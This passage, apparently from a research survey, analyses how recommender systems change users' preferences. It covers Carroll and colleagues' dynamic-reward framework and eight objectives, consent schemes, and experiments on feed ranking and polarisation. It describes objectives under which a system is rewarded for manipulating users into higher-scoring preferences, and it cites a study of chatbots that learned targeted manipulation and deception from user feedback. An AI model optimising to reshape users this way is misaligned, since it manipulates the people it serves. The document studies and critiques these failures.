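Franklin and colleagues report that companies have largely dropped systems based on users' stated preferences, such as ratings, because these systems predict behaviour less well. The MovieLens results suggest that companies may have gone too far, since adding members' guesses to all the machine predictions cut the squared error by 26%. However, this improvement only gives a company a reason to ask which film someone will enjoy, not whether they want to become a different sort of viewer.

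### A practical question

Ashton and Franklin propose asking users for consent before showing them content that would change them, a little like the warnings in film classifications. They also suggest showing users what the system has inferred about them. A user who learns that the system has labelled them a fan of 1970s musicals can say whether they recognise that taste as their own.

The music app might ask: "We could play you some jazz every day for the next month. Many people who start with pop come to prefer jazz this way, and they then use our app more. Would you like this?" The user could answer yes, no or not sure, and could press a button to stop at any time. The user would then know how their taste may change, how the app would change it, and what the company would gain.

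*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) found that people answer questions they have no strong view on. The "not sure" option matters because a system can give those answers too much weight. The wording also matters. "Would you like to deepen your political commitments?" and "Would you like to become more partisan?" could describe the same feed, so someone other than the company should probably write the question.

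The listener's consent would permit the app to make this change, by this method, for this month. It wouldn't permit the app to make the listener more dependent on it or try to change their politics. A refusal would rule out deliberately working towards the change, but it wouldn't require a news app to hide every partisan article from a reader who searches for one.

Silence may be the most common response. On MovieLens, users left 98.8% of three million prompts unanswered, although a single question at sign-up would presumably get a higher response rate. If silence counted as a yes, the news app could convert almost everyone. A safer default is to give the recommender no credit for changing tastes, with exceptions for people who ask for them. This default disadvantages listeners who would have said yes but never answered.

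The app could ask the user again after the month is over. If the user regrets the change, the app has good reason to stop and offer the old mix of songs back. Satisfaction is much weaker evidence that the change was legitimate, because a news reader converted by recommendations might also report being satisfied.

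## Which of a user's changing preferences should be the judge

When a recommender changes its users' tastes, someone has to decide whether to judge the result by the old tastes or the new ones. Sunstein (2024) raises a similar question about nudges. Designers make this choice even if they don't mean to. They judge every recommendation by the user's original tastes if they freeze the preference model, and by the user's current tastes if they train the feed on clicks.

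In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues express these choices in one mathematical framework and compare them on the same cases.

### A decision model in which the reward can change

Researchers usually model a system that acts over many steps as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic reward Markov decision process* lets it change, and has five parts:

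- S, the possible states of the outside world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person;
- A, the system's actions;
- T, the probability of each next state s′ and next cognitive state θ′, given the current s and θ and the action a;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's scores, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it is much the same as the user state. The scores are whatever the best available method of learning preferences would find for someone in that state. Carroll and colleagues don't assume that one "true" reward function underlies the scores. Recovering it would require either an exact model of human bias or people in an ideal frame of mind, and the researchers expect to have neither.

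In this model, a person in one cognitive state can score steps that take place when they are in another. For example, a reader with broad taste can score the partisan articles shown on day nine, even if the reader would be partisan by then.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected total score under R_θ alone. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. The news example is ambiguous if we use clicks as scores, because the user clicks more on balanced items when their taste is broad and more on partisan items when it is partisan.

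Carroll and colleagues argue that including θ in the state of an ordinary decision process doesn't settle which preferences should be the judge, because it either means scoring each step by the person's taste at the time, which is only one possible answer, or leaves the question open. They also prove that once the designer has chosen how to score a whole history, an ordinary decision process can express that choice by storing the history in the state and giving the entire reward at the end.

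### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The full scores for Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist from the section on incentives, also cover what happens when the system leaves him alone:

| Bob's cognitive state | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories, he is in the influenced state at the next step, and if it leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see this material, even at times when he would be a conspiracy theorist. Once influenced, he wants to see it at all times, including those when he would not be one, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

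With these scores, a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them influences him only if it plans at least three steps ahead, because his initial objection counts once and his approval counts at every later step. Over two steps, influencing him earns −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100.

Adding the scores assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale. It also lets each version endlessly adjust his scores to outweigh the other's. A defender of this sum could say that if the influence were so bad, natural Bob would have given it a score low enough to outweigh everything that followed, but influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response.

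Carroll and colleagues show how badly that assumption can go wrong. In another of their examples, a person initially gives a score of 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, the person gives them 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer being left alone by 5 points. But over three steps, the system gets 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 by influencing the person twice and then stopping, compared with 15 for never doing it. The system overrides a preference that both versions share because the influenced person gives both options higher scores.

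### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R(t; θ) is the score that someone in state θ gives step t, θ₀ is the person's initial state, θₜ the state at step t, and θ_H the state at the end. The system maximises the expected value of the formula in each row except the last, which sets conditions on the policy.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
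| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(t; θₜ) | People should judge each moment as they live through it | Rewards turning people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(t; θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores every objection from before the change |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(t; θ₀) | If later preferences don't count, there should be no reason to change them | Can lock people into old preferences or push them away from those preferences |
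| Natural-shift reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R(t; θ) | People should be free to change as they would have without the system | Gives up on improving on natural change, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(t; θₜ), if preferences evolve exactly as under inaction | With influence ruled out, it is safe to serve current preferences | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
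| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the present step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Still allows influence such as clickbait, and reduces performance |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(t; θ_c) for a chosen state θ_c | One set of preferences is the right one | Someone has to choose it, and the system can still push people away from it |
| Unanimity ("ParetoUD") | For every reachable θ, Σₜ R(t; θ) is at least as high in expectation as under inaction | No version of the person should lose because the system exists | Often allows only inaction |

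The unanimity rule's second condition is Pareto efficiency. Among the policies that meet the first condition, the system must pick one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making things worse for another.

Several methods from earlier sections roughly match one of these objectives. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement use something like real-time reward, and frozen preference models use initial reward. Path-specific objectives with a policy baseline resemble natural-shift reward. Training a language model on people's ratings of its answers resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and reading it may already have changed their views.

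If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his preferences, the best policy under initial reward keeps him one, and converts him again if he recovers. Asking him for his preferences every month might not help, because the system would have kept him asking for more of the same.

### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can also have the opposite fault and push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of this from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit recalls that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and that he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He then lost it, though he thought no less of poetry, and he asks whether the old desire still gives him a reason to write poems.

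In the adapted version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. By his initial preferences, the best policy is to get him writing and keep him writing, even though every further step scores −10 by his new preferences.

Natural-shift and myopic reward also push Derek into poetry. Under final reward, the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, apparently so that he is ambitious again when he judges the outcome. Real-time reward turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it leaves Derek alone because it counts his unhappiness as a poet. So an objective can protect one of them without protecting the other.

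Most of the eight objectives choose between preferences by *when* the person has them, and Parfit's discussion suggests why this works badly. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone who plans to swim when the moon rises may want to only if they still feel like it then. The music listener's taste for pop is presumably like this, since few people want to keep hearing pop once they stop enjoying it. The news reader's wish to stay open-minded is more like Parfit's wish to be a poet, which was not conditional in this way. Initial reward holds both people to their original preferences despite this difference.

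Parfit also says that people who expect to grow wiser should give their future values more weight, while people who expect their ideals to decay should trust their earlier ones. He thinks neither expectation is more justified in general. He takes an example from Thomas Nagel of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but knows that in twenty years he will value security and status. Parfit argues that the young man can't rationally give equal weight to what he now thinks worthwhile and what he now thinks worthless. If he came to see his later values as wiser, he would in effect have changed his mind already. When someone holds a value matters less here than whether the change was an improvement, which the scores don't record.

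### The unanimity rule

The unanimity rule avoids choosing between versions of the person. It also never compares scores between versions, so it can't wrongly favour the one that gives higher scores.

The rule does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and a system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore lets the system persuade Taylor to take up either career, but it doesn't determine which. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether there is a better way to choose than breaking the tie arbitrarily.

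The rule generalises the test of asking people both before and after a nudge, so Pettigrew's objection to that test applies to it too. The rule would allow the nudge towards adoption that leaves a parent valuing both possible lives far less, because it does not depend on whether the person has moved from values by which their life goes well to values by which it goes badly.

The more common complaint is that the rule allows too little. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and when people's earlier and later preferences conflict sharply, it may be the only option that does. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, but suggest that if none of the actions a system could take is unambiguously good, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it.

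### The objectives applied to the two apps

For the news app, suppose that "inaction" means showing a fixed page of balanced items, so that the reader's taste would stay broad without the app's influence. Over ten days, the objectives give these results:

| Objective | Ten balanced items | Ten partisan items | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 5.0 | 8.4 | Partisan |
| Final reward | 5.0 | 9.0 | Partisan |
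| Initial reward | 5.0 | 3.0 | Balanced |
| Natural-shift reward | 5.0 | 3.0 | Balanced |
| Constrained real-time reward | 5.0 | Not allowed | Balanced |
| Myopic reward (first day) | 0.5 | 0.3 | Balanced |
| Privileged reward, broad taste | 5.0 | 3.0 | Balanced |
| Privileged reward, partisan taste | 2.0 | 9.0 | Partisan |
| Unanimity | 5.0 by broad taste, 2.0 by partisan | 3.0 by broad taste, 9.0 by partisan | Balanced |

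Final reward is the most dangerous of these. Under real-time reward, the app turns the reader partisan only if it plans at least two days ahead. Under final reward, planning one day ahead is enough, because the reader would rate the partisan item after it had made them partisan, giving it 0.9 instead of 0.3.

Lengthening the period doesn't stop real-time reward from favoring policies that change the person, either. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about finite problems with two cognitive states, no randomness and an irreversible change. If the person's average score after the change can exceed the best average available without it, every optimal policy over a long enough period changes the person. The news example meets these conditions, since the average approaches 0.9 clicks a day after the change and 0.5 without it.

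Five objectives keep the reader broad, though myopic reward does so only if the system really is myopic. Suppose the app predicts how many clicks each item will lead to over the next ten days and shows the item with the highest prediction. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining such a system on the data it produces, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the same policy as long-term planning, even though it seems to consider only today's choice. For this app, that policy is to show partisan items. They point out that in 2016 YouTube's recommender used predicted watch time over a whole session.

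The unanimity rule protects the reader only because it compares plans with a balanced page. If inaction instead means a random feed in which half the items are partisan, it scores 4.0 by broad taste and 5.5 by partisan taste. The only fixed plans that match both scores show five balanced items and five partisan ones, and all of these plans turn the reader partisan.

A designer who doesn't want to choose one taste could use a weighted average of the two, which is privileged reward with a mixed judge. The app then shows balanced items only if broad taste gets more than seven ninths of the weight. An equal split produces a partisan reader, even though it might look neutral.

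The music app has the same numbers, so the same results apply, with pop in place of balanced items and jazz in place of partisan ones. The five objectives that protect the news reader make the music app play pop for ten days to someone who joined hoping to learn to like jazz. Real-time and final reward give this listener what they want, but only because these objectives would have changed any user's taste. Privileged reward works for both apps if the designer picks broad taste for the reader and jazz taste for the listener, but the designer can't derive those choices from the numbers.

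### Why the structure isn't enough

Carroll and colleagues built a counterpart to Bob's case with the same structure and scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with energetic Diana in this case but with natural Bob in the other.

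A criterion that uses only the states, actions, transition probabilities and scores must give the same verdict on any two cases that share all of these. If the right verdicts differ, the criterion must be wrong about one of them. This applies to any such criterion, including ones nobody has proposed yet, and better estimates of the same quantities wouldn't change the result.

The argument assumes that the right verdicts differ, which is open to dispute for Bob and Diana. Diana has said that she doesn't want a nudge, and a trainer that nudges her anyway may be paternalistic. Someone who thinks the trainer should leave her alone can give both cases the same verdict. Carroll and colleagues mark the policy of nudging her as hard to assess and use the contrast only for the sake of argument.

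The premise is much stronger for the two apps, since the listener wants the change and the reader doesn't. But the click figures omit the listener's wish, so the fault may lie with the model rather than with criteria based on structure.

### Adding the missing information

Carroll and colleagues accept that one could blame the model in this way, and say that anything relevant to the verdict arguably belongs in the model. But they doubt that designers could include all of it. The two apps show how much adding a single factor to the model can affect the verdict.

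Suppose the listener expresses a wish for jazz when the music app asks at sign-up, and the app adds 0.3 to the listener's initial score for each jazz song, raising it from 0.3 to 0.6. Under both initial reward and natural-shift reward, ten jazz songs now score 6.0 and ten pop songs score 5.0. Myopic reward favours jazz by 0.6 to 0.5. The unanimity rule also allows jazz, because jazz scores higher than pop under both the listener's initial preferences (6.0 to 5.0) and a jazz lover's (9.0 to 2.0). The news reader has no such wish, so the news scores do not change. Four of the five cautious objectives now give the right verdict on both apps. The fifth, constrained real-time reward, still forbids the change in taste and plays jazz only on the last day, when its effect on taste comes too late to count.

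So the reply is partly right, but the designer still had to decide whether to ask and how much the answer should count. A bonus below 0.2 would have left the listener with pop. The bonus is also an awkward way to record a wish about one's own tastes, because it applies to the songs rather than to the change in taste. Carroll and colleagues suggest a more direct method, letting people score the change from one reward function to another.

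But consent doesn't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Both object beforehand, approve afterwards, and then want the influence to continue even if they return to their original state. They differ in how the change comes about. Exercise gives Diana energy, while Bob presumably comes to believe things that are false.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds a similar need to know the mechanism behind changes in people's moral judgements. Over several sessions, some participants came to rely on fewer features of the cases. Their answers would shift in the same way whether they had stopped considering all the information or had settled on what mattered to them. In the first case, a designer should probably disregard the change. In the second, the later judgements are the better guide.

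A designer could model part of the mechanism by separating beliefs from preferences, as *Constructive Alignment* does, and then score Bob's experience by what he would think of it if he held true beliefs. Carroll and colleagues consider this separation important but point out that it requires further value judgements, such as which beliefs to correct. This approach would also do little for a news reader who became partisan by reading a one-sided selection of true stories.

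Adding the domain is easier. The earlier fix for tutors, which forbids influence only on certain subjects, would match intuition in all four cases if it allowed influence on music and exercise but not on politics and conspiracy theories. But it would also allow a system to change the taste of a listener who wanted to keep liking pop, and forbid it from influencing a voter who asked for help making up their mind. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone can write one objective that handles every domain on a social network, where a feed may affect people's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties at once.

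*Constructive Alignment* proposes dividing preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals to identity and values, and limiting the total conflict between layers over time. Suppose each day scores 1 if what a person wants at the moment conflicts with the kind of person they aim to be, and 0 otherwise. Playing jazz every day gives the listener a total of 1, from the first day, while playing pop gives 10. Showing partisan items gives an open-minded reader a total of 9, while showing balanced items gives 0. A limit of 2 would allow the jazz and forbid the partisan feed, even though both get the same clicks.

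This works only if the feed doesn't change the reader's deeper aims. If it changes them along with the reader's taste, the conflict disappears and the total falls to 0. *Constructive Alignment* also requires that people endorse what happened to them when they look back, but it judges this by their preferences at the end, and a reader whose preferences had changed thoroughly would endorse it. A feed that changed only what people click on would break these two limits, but it could satisfy both if it also changed who they wanted to be. The proposal's separate cap on influence could catch a feed that did this, but only by comparing it with a baseline that someone has to choose.

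## Whether a recommender's effect on real users can be measured

Influence caps, counterfactual harm and natural preference shifts all compare a user with the person that user would otherwise have become. Carroll and colleagues could check their estimates of this difference because they had programmed the users themselves. With real people, the nearest substitute is a randomised experiment. Researchers assign people at random to one of two feeds, wait, and ask both groups the same questions. The difference between the groups' average answers estimates

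E[Y(ranked)] − E[Y(baseline)]

where Y(ranked) is the answer a person would give after using the ranked feed, and Y(baseline) is the answer the same person would give after using the alternative. Nobody can give both answers, but each group supplies one of the two averages.

Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing political party. People rate how warmly they feel towards each party's supporters, from 0 to 100 degrees. Researchers also report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

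### Switching the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on a study of more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which some of these users got posts in time order for three months instead of the usual ranked feed. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Those on Facebook also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. But the users' political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

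If a study turns off people's ranked feed and their politics barely change, the ranking may still have influenced their politics earlier. Nearly everyone in such a study has already used the ranked feed for years, so the study measures what happens when the ranking stops.

A later experiment measured both directions. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. A quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table gives the effects in SD:

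| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning on the ranked feed moved users' opinions on current issues to the right, but turning it off had no significant effect on them. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is partly because of the accounts people follow. Users who got the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those who gave it up kept following the same accounts. Even if the newly exposed users' feeds had been shown in chronological order, they would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had stayed on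 the chronological setting. The ranking can therefore still affect what users see after they switch to a chronological feed.

The news example shows how misleading a switch-off test can be. Suppose researchers take readers whom the app has already made partisan and move half of them to balanced items. Because the change is permanent, both halves stay partisan, and the researchers measure no effect on taste. If they ran the same experiment with new readers, they would find that the app makes all of them partisan.

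The asymmetry on X might also reflect differences between the people who chose each feed. Users had picked their original feeds themselves, and those who opt for a chronological feed may react differently to the same posts. Differences in age, education and similar characteristics don't explain the asymmetry. A stronger test would assign new users to a feed at random and later move half of each group to the other feed.

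### Changing what the ranking promotes

Researchers can also alter a ranked feed without the platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X as they loaded. A language model identified political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, and feeds were unaltered for the first three.

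People who saw fewer of these posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise; the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Anger and sadness, measured by surveys inside the feed, also changed by about four or five points out of 100, but these changes had faded by the final survey. The changes in reposts, likes and time spent on X were not significant.

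X's ranking had no detectable effect on affective polarisation when compared with a chronological feed, but it made people about two degrees colder towards their opponents when compared with a feed that moved hostile posts down. The experiments took place a year apart and used different measures, so the contrast isn't exact, but it suggests that the choice of baseline matters for real feeds as well as simulated ones.

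The longest of these experiments ran for six months around the 2024 US election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings against the platforms' own on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 participants. One ranking promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another inserted news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

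On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and time on Reddit by 0.2. A company therefore can't assume that every less polarising feed will reduce engagement.

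But the changes slightly lowered users' ratings of their experience on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on average. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD but lowered these ratings by 0.068 SD, so whether a designer would keep it depends on which of the two measures they use to judge it.

### When choices change and opinions don't

Recommendations can strongly affect what people choose while having very little effect on what they think. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and tested it in four experiments with 8,883 people, who watched for 23 minutes on average. In three of the experiments, people chose their next video from a list of four. A balanced list had two videos from each side of a debate on gun control or the minimum wage. A slanted list had three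 from the same side as the last video and one from the other.

With slanted lists, the share of liberal videos chosen rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. Choosing at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, because the lists contained more videos from one side. Most opinions on the two policies did not change detectably. The exceptions, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates on a scale from 0 to 1.

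These results show why a company shouldn't treat a change in clicks as a change in taste without considering which items were on offer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out change over months or years, or in a small group of susceptible people.

### What users say they want to see

Another way to test a feed is to ask people about individual posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter (now X) over two weeks in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

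Compared with the chronological list, the engagement ranking showed tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to a political out-group (0.24 SD). Reading them made users feel worse about that out-group (0.17 SD). Users said they wanted to see the tweets in the engagement list slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological list. In Twitter's own tests, the engagement ranking had made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor measure of which political tweets they wanted.

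Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the ten tweets that each user rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement list, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other. Each user rated only about 20 tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to include. Still, a feed based on what people say they want could give them a more one-sided view of politics.

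The audit didn't measure meta-preferences. A user might want more tweets mocking the other party but not want to become more partisan. The ratings also came from people whom Twitter's ranking had already influenced.

### From an average to an individual

An average effect doesn't show how many people a feed changed. Suppose that 60% of readers with a news app's ranked feed become partisan, compared with 50% of readers with a balanced front page. The average effect is 10 percentage points. Survey results would be the same whether the feed made 10% of readers partisan and didn't affect the rest, or made 50% partisan and kept another 40% from becoming partisan.

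This is a serious problem for measuring counterfactual harm, because one person's gain doesn't cancel another's loss. If staying broad is worth 1 to each reader and becoming partisan is worth 0, the average harm could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. A larger sample would make the estimates of 60% and 50% more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. To narrow it, the designer would have to assume something about individuals, for instance that the feed never makes anyone less partisan.

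Showing the same person each feed in turn doesn't isolate each feed's effect when changes last, because a reader who has become partisan under one feed may still be partisan when the next begins. Researchers can compare smaller groups, but this requires many more participants. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that the rightward shift occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but their sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

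Experiments are better suited to checking the influence budgets in *Constructive Alignment*, because these budgets limit an *average* gap. If a regulator specified the baseline and the survey questions, researchers could estimate that gap at each survey, though they couldn't check a separate budget for each reader.

The size of an effect doesn't show whether it was manipulation. In the experiment with hostile posts, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes that weren't part of the study. All of them had consented to take part. A platform that secretly made the same adjustment to make people feel warmer towards their opponents would be influencing them intentionally and covertly, even if most people would welcome the result. To apply the criteria based on reason and endorsement, researchers would have to add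 the disclosure test and ask participants beforehand about the change itself.

### Slow change and whole networks

Political identities may take longer to change than any of these studies lasted. The University of St.Gallen makes this point about the X experiment, which shifted opinions on current issues but not partisanship. Stray and colleagues think six months was probably long enough for the effect to stabilize, because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. Their argument seems more convincing for users' habits on a platform than for political loyalties, which people may have held for decades.

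The economist Tom Cunningham, who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, thinks people have read too much into the small effects found in experiments at Meta. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, he puts the effect on affective polarisation in three of these experiments below 0.03 SD, compared with a rise of 1.1 SD across the United States over 40 years. But the experiments changed each participant's feed only for a short time and did not change the feeds of their friends and family. He roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, which would turn an effect of 0.03 SD into one of 0.3 to 0.6 SD.

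Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar increase. His multiplier is a judgement about what the experiments leave out, so it can't replace a measurement of the total effect.

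The network effects missing from these experiments could be large. If a platform changed everyone's feed, politicians and journalists would learn which posts now reached people and might write differently. Their posts would then reach users in both groups of any later experiment, so comparing the groups would not reveal the change. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide version of their rankings to reduce polarisation by more than their experiment did, but their design couldn't test that prediction.

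*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that a chronological feed consistently reduces the segregation of a debate, an effect that appears only when one studies the system as a whole. This is compatible with the null result for affective polarisation on X, because people's feelings about their opponents can stay the same while the pattern of who interacts with whom changes. To measure such effects experimentally, researchers could randomise whole communities instead of individuals, but people follow accounts far outside their own communities, so the groups would still influence each other.

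People also move between platforms. Michigan Public (2023) reports that Facebook users with the chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and used some of that time on Instagram instead. Their outcomes therefore reflect a different mix of platforms as well as a different Facebook feed.

### Who can run the experiment

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the X study, describes platforms in its abstract as having the "sole power" to study the effects of feed ranking. The researchers got around this with a browser extension, but it works only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It can also rearrange only the posts it can collect. The researchers couldn't search all of X, so to show people more hostile posts, they had to take them from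 other participants' feeds.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a platform's own settings, but only while the company keeps those settings available. The company may also change its ranking during the study without telling anyone. Researchers who work with the company get better data and larger samples, but they can run only the experiments it agrees to.

Small effects are expensive for independent researchers to detect. With only a final survey, an experiment needs about 17,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. Asking the same questions beforehand reduces that number, since researchers can then compare changes in people's answers. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024) put the cost of recruiting and paying enough participants to test one ranking at about $50,000. A platform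 can assign millions of users to a new feed at little extra cost, and companies already do this to see which ranking keeps people on the site longest.

Companies have less reason to add questions about attitudes, because a company that finds its feed makes people more hostile has to either give up a profitable ranking or knowingly keep one that has this effect. Without those questions, critics have to find the evidence themselves.

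Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks such as threats to elections. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. They list data used to personalise recommendations and the results of companies' tests of new features as examples of what researchers can request.

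This could reveal much about existing experiments, but it doesn't let researchers order new ones. If a company tested a feed on millions of people and recorded only their clicks, its files won't show what happened to their opinions. Article 38 may be more useful for new experiments, because it requires the same platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Researchers could pay volunteers to switch to or from that version and survey them over several years, as long as enough of them stayed in the study.

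## Which criteria can be written into a training objective

A criterion can be used in training only if a computer can calculate or approximate it from data the company has. Training requires a score for each of the thousands of policies the system tries, so an experiment that takes months is practical only for testing a finished feed.

Researchers have trained simulated recommenders on two of the five criteria, incentive and natural evolution, and have tried the other three with game-playing agents and chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users and tried to filter out the harmful replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions from real users. Both chatbot trials match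 the criteria only loosely, because the filter looked for harm in general, and users give a heart to approve of a reply, which is different from endorsing a change in themselves.

| Criterion | What the designer must know | What the designer must assume | Where researchers have tried training | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Which parts of the user are off limits, and how they would develop by default | Influence that isn't aimed at those parts does little harm | A simulated news service (Farquhar and colleagues) | Ignores accidental harm and gives no credit for welcome change |
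| Intent | What else the system could do, and whether it would switch if the result were guaranteed | The system always finds its best policy | Two small games (Sahbane and colleagues) | Clears systems that are reckless |
| Bypassing reason | How the influence works on people | A second program can recognise bad influence | Simulated chats, with mixed results (Williams and colleagues) | Misses harm that no single item shows |
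| Natural evolution | How preferences would have developed without the system | A formula for how people choose, and a fair baseline | Simulated users (Carroll and colleagues) | Changes its verdict with the baseline |
| Endorsement | What users want to become | Answers predate the influence and still hold | A live chatbot, using hearts as a stand-in (Han and colleagues) | Treats satisfaction after the change as consent |

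A company can partly check some of these assumptions. When Carroll and colleagues gave their model a wrong formula for how people choose, it also became worse at predicting choices it hadn't been trained on. A company can observe this kind of failure without knowing anyone's real preferences. But it can't tell from click data whether a baseline is fair or whether a sign-up answer still reflects what someone wants.

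### Removing, penalising, constraining and auditing

How well a criterion works depends on how the designer uses it. The designer can remove an incentive by changing what counts as reward. For example, a path-specific objective leaves out clicks gained by changing users' tastes, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many extra clicks would justify making a reader more partisan.

With a penalty, the designer subtracts an amount for influence and the system maximises what remains, so it will still influence people whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. The earlier news app calculation shows how this can fail. It gave equal weight to actual engagement, engagement under the reader's initial taste, and engagement under the taste that a random, half-partisan feed would have produced. The partisan plan scored 19.2 and the balanced plan 12.6, so the system would choose the partisan plan.

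Carroll and colleagues describe such a mix as a way of hedging bets between several reasonable ideas of value. The hedge fails here because the partisan plan scores higher on two of the three parts, actual and random-feed engagement. Even without the random feed, the partisan plan wins by 11.4 (8.4 + 3.0) to 10.0 (5.0 + 5.0). For the balanced plan to win, initial taste must then count more than 1.7 times as much as actual taste, or more than 4.3 times if the random feed stays in at its present weight. A designer who raised the random feed's weight to make the app more cautious would instead increase the partisan plan's lead.

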